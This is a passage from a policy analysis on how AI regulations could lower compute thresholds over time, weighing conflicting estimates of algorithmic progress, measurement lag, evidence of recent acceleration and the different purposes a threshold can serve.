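None of these intervals reflects doubt about what a study measures. In their conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Dividing 10^26 by those two totals gives 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^21. More perplexity scores would narrow the bootstrap interval, but they wouldn't show which total applies to models near a threshold or remove the selection bias that Whitfill describes.

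Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The 8-month figure is the pretraining estimate, and the only one that measures training compute. The 6-month figure comes from a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the 7.5-month figure from the falling price of running models. A lawmaker could easily mistake the three for confirmations of one rate.

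### Why the ranges cannot simply be pooled

The least reliable study would determine the combined range if we simply took the lowest and highest of all the published bounds. With the NeurIPS version included, that range would run from no progress to about a 10,000-fold improvement a year.

Another way is to keep only the rates that every range includes. For the five ranges in the table, that leaves roughly 1.9 to 6.3 times a year. This overlap isn't a consensus, because it can only shrink as researchers add estimates, even poor ones, and one biased study can move or eliminate it.

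Forecasts from before most of these studies show how that can happen. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's assumptions at the time with those of participants in a forecasting tournament. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 to 4.5 times. The superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected 0.09 to 0.2, or 1.2 to 1.6 times. The ranges don't overlap, and their widths aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval and the superforecasters' is a 90% one. Most later estimates are faster than the superforecasters expected, although their forecasts cover 2024 to 2030.

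A statistician might instead average the estimates and calculate a margin of error for the average. If four estimates have equal margins and independent errors, the margin for their average is half as wide. But these errors are not independent. Scher and Whitfill and colleagues both used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Epoch AI researchers led the Rosetta Stone study. If Epoch AI overestimates the compute of certain models, several studies will be wrong together. For n estimates with the same margin m and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the margin for the average is

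m × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With four estimates and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.79m, so averaging narrows the range by only about a fifth. Nobody has measured the actual correlation.

The ranges also mean different things. A bootstrap interval describes how a result varies when a researcher resamples the data. The Rosetta Stone range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest bound for any Llama family to the highest, and has no overall probability attached. A personal judgment is what one person believes after reading the evidence, including the other studies, so pooling it with those studies would count the same evidence twice.

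### Ho's review and his own guess

The most useful summary of the evidence is Anson Ho's personal judgment in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and declines to endorse 3 times a year or any other single figure as established. He does give a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but says it might change from day to day.

His comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b gives 2 to 5 times a year, which is slower than his best guess of 10. Another comparison makes him uneasy about that guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10 times a year implies a gain of about a million times between them, which he says "seems crazy" given how similar their designs are.

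If a law used his guess of 10 times a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^23 after three years. At the ends of his interval, it would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^20, which differ by a factor of more than 15,000. His central rate is also faster than the 2024 preprint's fast bound of 6.3 times a year. A legislature that adopted that bound to be cautious would therefore still lower its threshold more slowly than the study's lead author now thinks the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Part of the difference is that his guess includes post-training.

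Ho's 80% interval leaves a one-in-five chance that the true rate is outside it. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the matching 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 117 times a year, which includes 1, or no progress. Comparing his 80% interval directly with the 95% intervals in the table would make him seem more certain than he is.

The review gives the Rosetta Stone range as 2 to 50 times a year, but the paper itself says 1 to 50. If a law used the lower bound, this small discrepancy would change its threshold after three years from 1.25 × 10^25 with the review's figure to 10^26 with the paper's, which is no reduction at all.

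### How to average two rates

Suppose a legislature decides to split the difference between halving times of 8 and 16 months. The average of the two numbers is 12 months. But a halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year and one of 16 months means 0.75, and the average of those rates is 1.125 halvings a year, or one every 10.7 months. Other rules give still other answers:

| What the law averages | Equivalent halving time | Threshold after 5 years |
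|---|---|---|
| Halving times | 12 months | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Halvings per year | 10.7 months | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Annual factors (2.83 and 1.68) | 10.2 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| The two thresholds, after 5 years | 12.9 months | 4.0 × 10^24 |

Averaging the thresholds doesn't give a constant rate of decline, because the slower schedule's threshold is soon so much larger that it dominates the average. After ten years, the equivalent halving time is about 14 months, and it keeps moving toward the slower schedule's 16 months.

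Averaging halvings per year is the best default because halvings add up over time. If progress ran at the 8-month rate for one year and the 16-month rate for the next, the compute needed would halve 2.25 times in 24 months, or about once every 10.7 months.

How the estimates are combined matters more when they are further apart. In the Rosetta Stone study, the central figure of 6 times a year comes from averaging the effect of compute across the three Llama families and then calculating a rate. The three families' separate rates are 5, 4 and 20, which have a mean of 9.7 and a median of 5. After three years, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^23 with a rate of 6, 1.1 × 10^23 with 9.7, and 8 × 10^23 with 5.

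The gap is wider still between the median of 16 times a year and the weighted average of nearly 60 in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher chose the weights subjectively. After three years, a threshold based on the weighted average would be more than 40 times lower than one based on the median. A law that refers to "the average of published estimates" would therefore leave the most important decision to whoever calculates the average. It should specify both the quantity to average and the weights.

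### What each error costs

Averaging still treats a threshold that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad, and they may not be. Using the preprint's figures, this is how far off the threshold would be after three years:

| Rate in the law | If the true halving time is 14.3 months | If it is 8.4 months | If it is 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bound (14.3 months) | Right | 3.4 times too high | 45 times too high |
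| Central value (8.4 months) | 3.4 times too low | Right | 13 times too high |
| Fast bound (4.5 months) | 45 times too low | 13 times too low | Right |

The central value avoids the two worst cases, but the error in the threshold is about four times as large if the true rate is at the fast end of the range as at the slow end. A halving time of about 6.8 months would limit the error to a factor of 6.7 in either direction.

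Policy papers often use the central value without its range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, cites algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year and concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to grow or start out large. That conclusion holds for any substantial rate of progress, but how fast monitoring has to expand depends on the range, which the paper leaves out.

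A threshold that is too high misses capable models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in December 2026 that a cutoff of 10^26 alone would have this problem, and said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports that Anthropic has recommended a cutoff of 10^25 since June. A threshold that started at 10^26 in October 2023, with Executive Order 14110, would have had to halve every 9.6 months to reach 10^25 by June 2026. That halving time is close to the pretraining estimate, but the match is weak evidence for the estimate because the recommended cut is a round factor of ten.

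When a threshold is too low, developers of fairly harmless models have to pay for evaluations and reports, and the regulator has less time for riskier models. This is usually easier to undo than a threshold that is too high, because a regulator can exempt a developer later but can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights. That is a reason to choose a rate of algorithmic progress somewhat faster than the central estimate, as long as the duties on developers are light. If the law requires a license or bans training above the threshold, covering harmless models does much more harm.

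A legislature could make this trade-off explicit. Suppose each halving by which the threshold is too high does three times as much harm as each halving by which it is too low. Choosing a slightly faster rate helps if the true rate is faster still and hurts if it is slower, so the expected gain and loss balance at the rate that the true rate has a one in four chance of exceeding. With the bell curve fitted to Ho's guess, that is about 23 times a year. If a threshold that is too low does three times as much harm instead, because it regulates developers needlessly, the rate is about 4.3 times a year. After one year, the threshold would be 4.3 × 10^24 in the first case and 2.3 × 10^25 in the second. Both figures depend on one person's judgment, so they are more useful for showing how much the legislature's priorities matter than for setting a schedule.

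The law can also limit the harm from a threshold that falls too fast by covering only large companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply its rules above 10^25 FLOP only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, that covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. With such a test, even a threshold that fell much too fast would not reach a university or a small startup, so the law could use a faster rate with little downside. But however low the threshold was, the test would also exclude a small company that matched a leading model cheaply, for example by distillation.

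### How many models each error affects

Kumar and Manning give some idea of how many models are at stake. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. They forecast these cumulative totals, with 90% intervals:

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
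| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

With the preprint's slow bound, a schedule that started at 10^26 at the end of 2025 would reach 1.7 × 10^25 at the end of 2028, covering somewhere between 81 and 165 models on the median forecast. The central rate would take the threshold to 5.1 × 10^24 and the fast bound to 3.9 × 10^23, below the lowest threshold in the forecast. Older figures suggest how quickly coverage can grow at lower thresholds. In 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included 4 models above 10^25, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The true numbers were probably higher, especially at the lower thresholds, because the dataset includes only notable models and small ones are less likely to qualify.

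Later developments cast some doubt on the forecast for 10^26. It implies about 17 new models above that level in 2026, and it assumes that developers keep dividing their compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26, some with much less. Other developers may have trained enough models above that level to compensate. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27. But Kumar and Manning's data depend on outside estimates of training compute, which Anthropic says have been too high for Claude, so some models in the earlier counts may not have crossed the thresholds.

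If the forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 is too high, a fixed threshold there covers fewer models than lawmakers expected, and lowering it adds less to the regulator's workload. That weakens the case for choosing the slow bound just to keep the number of covered models manageable. The workload under the fast bound is still uncertain, because after a few years the threshold falls far enough to cover models that nobody has counted properly.

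### A precedent in the consumer price index

Governments have written uncertain rates into formulas before. The United States adjusts Social Security benefits and income-tax brackets for inflation, and in the 1990s it used the consumer price index for both. In December 1996, a commission appointed by the Senate and led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Much of the bias came from new products and improvements in quality, which are hard to measure for much the same reasons as algorithmic progress. Over ten years, an error of 1.1 points makes an indexed payment about 12% higher than intended. Congress did not subtract the commission's figure from the formula, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics improved its methods. A change in 1999 to how it averaged many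 individual prices lowered measured inflation by roughly 0.2 points a year, so later benefit increases were slightly smaller without a new vote on benefits.

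## What old data and late publication do to the threshold

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index every month, about two weeks after the month it covers, but estimates of algorithmic progress come out irregularly and often describe models that are already old. The measurement lag is the time between a change in the pace of algorithmic progress and its appearance in an estimate the law can use. During that lag, the threshold keeps falling at the old pace.

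### From a new technique to a rate in law

Developers use a new technique for some time before they release a model that benefits from it. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that pretraining improvements take perhaps three to six months to show up. But if gw is right that OpenAI's Spud model combined two years of research, some of its methods were up to two years old by the time outsiders could see their effect.

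After the release, outsiders have to work out how the developer trained the model, and Kaplan acknowledges that companies rarely share data such as loss curves. In March 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ho and colleagues could cite only a rumor that it was a mixture-of-experts model. Testing also takes time and may be getting slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that new models' capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

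The eight-month estimate went through these steps:

| Step | Date | Time since the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers start using the newest methods in the data | Mostly undisclosed | |
| Developers release the newest models in the data | 2023 | |
| Ho and colleagues finish the dataset and post the preprint | March 2024 | 3 months |
| They publish the corrected version at NeurIPS | December 2024 | 1 year |
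| Epoch AI's review discusses Whitfill's critique and the bug he found | February 2026 | 2 years |
| A law using the estimate takes effect (hypothetical) | January 2027 | 3 years |
| The regulator first reviews the rate, if it does so every three years | January 2030 | 6 years |

Ho and colleagues released their preprint quickly, and most of the delay comes after that. A legislature could shorten the delay by two years by adopting an estimate as soon as it appears, but it would miss later corrections.

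Access to a company's records doesn't remove the delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published on November 5, about 13 months after the change began. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of that judgment almost four months after that date.

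The assessment also left out the figures most needed for a threshold formula. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent lawmakers from using a more current estimate that already exists.

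### An old level and an old rate

If the data are old, the law may start from an outdated figure for the compute a capability requires, or it may lower the threshold at an outdated rate.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when researchers measured it L years ago. If algorithmic progress has since divided the required compute by g each year, the capability now takes g^L times less compute. If g is 3 and the delay is two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is nine times too high on the day the law takes effect, and it stays nine times too high even if the formula then lowers it at exactly the right rate.

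The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. If algorithmic progress reduced compute requirements by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of those two years would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the end.

This error is easy to reduce by counting t in the declining threshold's formula from the month researchers measured the level, instead of the month the law took effect. The threshold then starts at 1.1 × 10^25 instead of 10^26.

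The correction works only if the rate is right. Let g0 be the rate in the law and g1 the true rate since the measurement. After L years, the threshold is (g1/g0)^L times what it should be. If progress sped up from 3x to 6x a year and the rate in the law stayed at 3x for two years, the threshold would be (6/3)^2 = 4 times what it should be. If g1 is smaller than g0, the factor is below one and the threshold is too low.

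The table shows both errors for a level of 10^26 measured two years before the law takes effect, with a rate of 3 in the law.

| True annual factor | Compute needed when the law takes effect | Threshold left at 10^26 | Threshold lowered to 1.1 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 36 times too high | 4 times too high |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 times too high | Right |
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.25 times too high | 4 times too low |

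An old level always makes the threshold too high if there is any progress. An old rate can cause an error in either direction, and the error keeps growing. In the last row, a threshold left at 10^26 would start 2.25 times too high but fall too fast, so it would be right after about 14 months and too low from then on.

Progress may slow from the rates measured in 2024 and 2025, because developers were adopting reasoning training then and the gains from it may run out.

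When a regulator finds that the rate of algorithmic progress has changed, updating the rate only stops the threshold's error from growing. If the threshold is four times too high when the regulator switches from a rate of 3 to a rate of 6, it stays four times too high. The regulator also has to divide the threshold by four or, better, measure again how much compute the capability takes. A new measurement removes all the errors that have built up since the last one, whatever caused them.

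### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to only the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is stricter than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

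Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The higher starting level would justify a single cut in the threshold, and the faster improvement may justify a new rate of decline.

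WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, unlike the conditions developers have focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and math, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

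METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a later period and includes unreleased models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

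Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why this is lower than 1.9. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. For a law that covers every developer, the 1.4 should count for more than the 1.9.

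Leaving out models that developers keep internal can lower an estimate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old pace, but he considers that account untenable once the internal models are included.

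### One speedup at each company

nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning explains both OpenAI's speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and points to the overall trend as support. If each acceleration had instead affected the whole industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. The overall trend followed OpenAI while it was ahead and then Anthropic after it caught up.

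METR explains Anthropic's acceleration differently. Its evaluators guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing part of the research, although they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind this judgment, so outsiders can't properly compare it with nostalgebraist's explanation.

dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of the two patterns also fits well. In this version, Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos and then rose about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that the speedup was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but also warns that the whole pattern could be noise. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major cause.

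Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is under half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the model he uses, doubling research labor alone raises the pace of progress by about 46%, while doubling both labor and computing power doubles it. His argument affects why algorithmic progress sped up, not whether it did, because compute used for experiments isn't part of the final model's training compute.

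Both explanations are reasons to doubt a rate measured before 2024, and they disagree mainly about what comes next. If nostalgebraist is right, each company will continue at its new, faster pace after the break, and the overall pace will stay near its current level once every leading developer has made the change. It could drop if reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale, and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be impossible to double again. If METR is right, better AI could make research faster still. OpenAI's loss curve, which bends in 2026 according to Cotra and Denain, doesn't show which explanation is right.

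### Subtracting the growth in compute

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This finding does not justify doubling the annual factor in the threshold formula from 3 to 6, because capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms.

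If a capability index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then a trend that is s times as steep means raising the annual growth in effective compute to the power s. The new rate of algorithmic progress is

new annual factor = (old annual factor × old growth in training compute)^s ÷ new growth in training compute

Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and training compute quadrupled, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. The table applies METR's different speedups to these invented starting values.

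| Speedup in the index | New annual factor if compute still grows 4 times | New annual factor if compute growth rose to 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 28 | 11 |

With a speedup of 1.4, algorithmic progress could have more than doubled or hardly changed, depending on how much compute developers added. With a speedup of 1.1 and much faster growth in compute, algorithmic progress would have slowed even though capabilities were improving faster.

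METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, and Lorica (2026) also highlights this finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The whole acceleration in capabilities must then come from other sources, so subtracting compute growth leaves algorithmic progress with a larger proportional increase than capability growth. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that efficiency would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast through better software alone.

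Her figures describe growth on a logarithmic scale, so if progress by a factor of 3 a year became 2.5 times as fast, the annual factor would be 3^2.5, or about 16. The halving time would fall from 7.6 months to about three. A legislature shouldn't adopt such a rate on this evidence. The calculation assumes that an index point always corresponds to the same proportional increase in effective compute, and a one-time jump or better tuning to benchmarks would inflate the result. It also covers only one company's best models, not catch-up progress.

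There is little public data to subtract for the industry as a whole, but Epoch AI's figures on chip sales are one substitute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. This is some evidence against a sudden increase in hardware as the cause of faster progress. But companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, so the training compute of individual models can grow much faster or slower than sales.

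### Long and short data windows

A regulator can make an estimate more current by using only recent models, but a shorter data window gives a noisier result. When Ho and colleagues left out all transformers, they lost roughly half their data. The estimated halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms had become less efficient.

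A long window has the opposite problem because it describes an older pace than the date of its newest model suggests. A line fitted to evenly spaced data describes the pace near the middle of the period. For data from 2012 to 2023, the middle is the start of 2018, nine years before a law that takes effect in January 2027. The center of Ho and colleagues' data is somewhat later because they had few models from before 2017. They checked for a change of pace using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020, so they couldn't have detected a change that began in 2022 or later.

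An idealized example shows how the two problems trade off. Suppose researchers can use eight models a year, evenly spaced, and that the compute each one needs typically differs from the trend by a factor of two. The standard error of the fitted rate, in halvings per year, is approximately

σ × √12 ÷ (W × √N)

Here W is the length of the window in years, N is the number of models, and σ is the typical scatter, which is one halving in this example. Suppose also that the true rate jumped from 3× to 6× per year two years ago.

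| Window | Models | Average estimate of the annual factor | 95% interval around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 6 | 1.1 to 32 |
| 2 years | 16 | 6 | 3.3 to 11 |
| 4 years | 32 | 4.2 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| 8 years | 64 | 3.3 | 3.1 to 3.6 |

The one-year window is right on average but too imprecise to use. The four- and eight-year windows give narrow intervals that exclude the current rate of 6, so a legislature that chose the estimate with the narrowest interval would choose the one furthest from the current rate. The eight-year window would have been best if the rate had stayed constant, so the regulator has to consider whether the pace has changed before choosing an estimate.

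Noticing the change also takes time. With these numbers, the interval from the two-, four- or eight-year window would take about a year and a half to exclude the old rate of 3. By then the threshold would be about 2.8 times too high, even if researchers published every result immediately. Real data are less tidy, so noticing the change would probably take longer.

A window of two to four years is a reasonable default, since the pace of capability growth seems to have changed at least once since 2024. The law should fix the window's length in advance, because otherwise companies and advocates could each argue for the length that produced the rate they wanted. It could also require the regulator to test the choice on past data, as Epoch AI tested its curves, by checking which window would have best predicted the following six months.

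The regulator could also calculate the rate over a longer window and investigate when the two rates differ. Waiting for a second review six months later would guard against reacting to a few unusual models. If the rate really had doubled, the delay would put the threshold off by a further factor of about 1.4. The regulator could remove that error by measuring the required compute again when it changed the rate.

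## How the choice depends on the purpose of the threshold

Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to catch every model that reaches a particular dangerous capability, to pick out the most capable models of the day for scrutiny, or to limit how far capability can advance. Each purpose requires a different measurement, and a threshold that only picks out the leading models may not need to fall.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend that laws include a purpose clause to limit how regulators may update them. Their example would let updates cover only the most advanced models in some domain, or models that substantially increase a named risk. A compute threshold would need to rise over time to cover only the most advanced models, which have tended to use more compute each year, but fall to keep covering models with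 a given dangerous capability, which need less compute each year.

### How efficiency gains spread capabilities and raise the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why catch-up and frontier progress happen at once. As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, which the paper calls the access effect and which resembles catch-up progress. A given budget also buys better performance. This is the performance effect, and it resembles frontier progress.

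In one example, a large developer is the first to reach some capability. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too. By then the large developer has more advanced capabilities. The length of the delay depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about four years behind if the compute needed for that capability fell threefold a year, and two years behind if it fell tenfold.

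Pilz and colleagues include cheaper hardware in their measure of efficiency, because cheaper hardware also lets more people train a given model. An estimate used for a threshold counted in operations should leave out hardware prices. If the compute needed halves every eight months and the price of compute halves every two years, the cost in dollars halves every six months. If a law halved its threshold every six months, the threshold after two years would be half as high as it should be.

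Their basic model assumes that everyone benefits from better methods at the same time. They acknowledge that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows the spread, and that some developers release their trained models, which lets others skip training. A compute threshold cannot catch someone who downloads a dangerous model instead of training one.

### Catching every model with a dangerous capability

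If a law is meant to catch every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, it needs a rate of catch-up progress that includes post-training and distillation, because the danger comes from the finished model, however it was trained. Scher's analysis of recent models measures this rate most directly, but it covers very few models. The eight-month estimate for pretraining has much better data but leaves out post-training, so it is probably too slow for this purpose unless selection bias has inflated the estimated rate.

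Covering every developer also requires a lower starting level. Suppose a typical developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach the capability and the most efficient one needs a third of that. The threshold then has to start at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to cover both. This gap exists on the first day and may not grow, so a faster rate of decline would be the wrong correction.

Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold has to fall to track a given level of risk, because society may get better at defending itself and a given capability may become less dangerous over time. But they also list influences that could make a given capability more dangerous, such as an increase in the number of malicious actors or AI helping attackers more than defenders. Weaker models would then pose the same risk, and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithmic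 progress alone implies. A law can avoid this difficulty by defining its target as a capability and leaving changes in risk to periodic review.

Nobody knows how much compute a capability takes if no model has reached it yet. The largest developers will probably reach it first, so regulators need to watch the leading models before they can set a threshold for everyone else.

### Picking out the most capable models of the day

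Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter. Training compute is easy to measure but only a crude guide to risk, so crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safety measures a developer needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though a platform of that size isn't necessarily harmful.

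A filter of this kind has to follow the leading models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 operations of training compute and suggested that a law could tie its threshold to the model with the most training compute, or set it at a tenth of that model's compute. If the largest training run uses 10^27 operations, Sacks's figure for the leading models, and that maximum grows fourfold a year, a threshold at a tenth of it would rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. If the threshold started at 10^26 and halved every eight months, it would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 over the same period, 128 times lower than the rising threshold.

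Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues for a threshold that slowly rises. Regulators would place it between the current generation of models and the next, test every model above it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. Only a handful of large companies would ever have to comply. The article sets aside the question of whether thresholds should fall in the long run, once dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models.

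Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that this spread is a reason to abandon compute thresholds for regulating models. If the threshold rises with the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it, while a fixed threshold eventually covers much of the industry. This is a sound objection to using one threshold for both purposes, but a law could use a rising threshold to require full evaluations of the leading models and a falling one to require only a short notification from other developers whose models might have reached a capability of concern. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiered requirements of this kind.

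A greater difficulty for the rising threshold is that the models trained with the most compute may not be the most capable. Many of the 2026 Claude models that stayed under 10^26 operations used "considerably less", according to a passage that backslashN quotes from Anthropic. A threshold tied to the largest training run would not cover them. It would also let one wasteful developer raise the threshold for everyone. If a company trained a mediocre model with 10^28 operations, a threshold at a tenth of that would exempt a much better model trained with 5 × 10^26.

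The threshold might therefore have to come down after all, but a regulator wouldn't need an estimate of algorithmic progress to know by how much. It could rank current models by capability, find out how much compute the top ten used, and set the threshold just below the lowest figure. To get those figures from developers below the threshold, the law would need to cover them in some other way, such as by company size. Another option is to cover any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, included this provision.

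The EU's AI Act fits this purpose best. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a group that changes over time. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. On their reading, a schedule that followed a fixed capability from 2024 would gradually stop matching the Act's definition.

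### Efficiency-adjustable reporting thresholds

Executive Order 14110 prompted a proposal to adjust its reporting threshold to account for efficiency. Regulators would choose a capability level above which they expect higher risks, then estimate how much compute a developer using standard methods needs to reach it. Developers would have to report a model if they used more compute than this amount, or if better methods let them reach the same capability with less. The argument for the proposal relies on the eight-month halving time because that estimate applies to language models, the main kind of model the order was meant to cover, and shows how quickly developers could get under a fixed threshold.

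The proposal doesn't turn the eight months into a schedule. If a threshold of 10^26 had started halving every eight months in October 2023, it would be at about 3.7 × 10^24 by December 2026. It would then cover more models than the 77 that Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts above 10^25 by the end of 2026.

A rule that only decides who must report should apply to the most powerful models at any given time if the government wants early warning of new capabilities, since those will probably appear in the leading models. A fixed capability level is the better target if the government wants to know who can build something already known to be dangerous, though one objection is that this makes the rule more complicated and harder to enforce. The order required developers to share the results of safety tests on very large models, which suggests that early warning was at least its main aim.

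The difficulty of enforcement is a strong objection to the proposal as it stands. A regulator applying the proposal would have to judge each developer's methods and estimate a model's capability, possibly before training. This amounts to regulating effective compute, which Heim and Koessler advise against for now because regulators lack standard methods, access to models and sometimes expertise. A schedule published in advance is much easier to enforce, since a developer only has to count operations and look up the current threshold.

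### Limiting how far capability can advance

Some proposals would use a compute threshold as a cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international system in which states prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers and restrict research that would make the cap less effective. If developers become able to train a catastrophically dangerous model below the cap, states have to lower it.

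*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap. One cap is at 10^24 FLOP, one is at 10^25 and two are at 10^27. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, equivalent to more than six years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year. The choice of starting level could therefore matter as much as the choice of rate.

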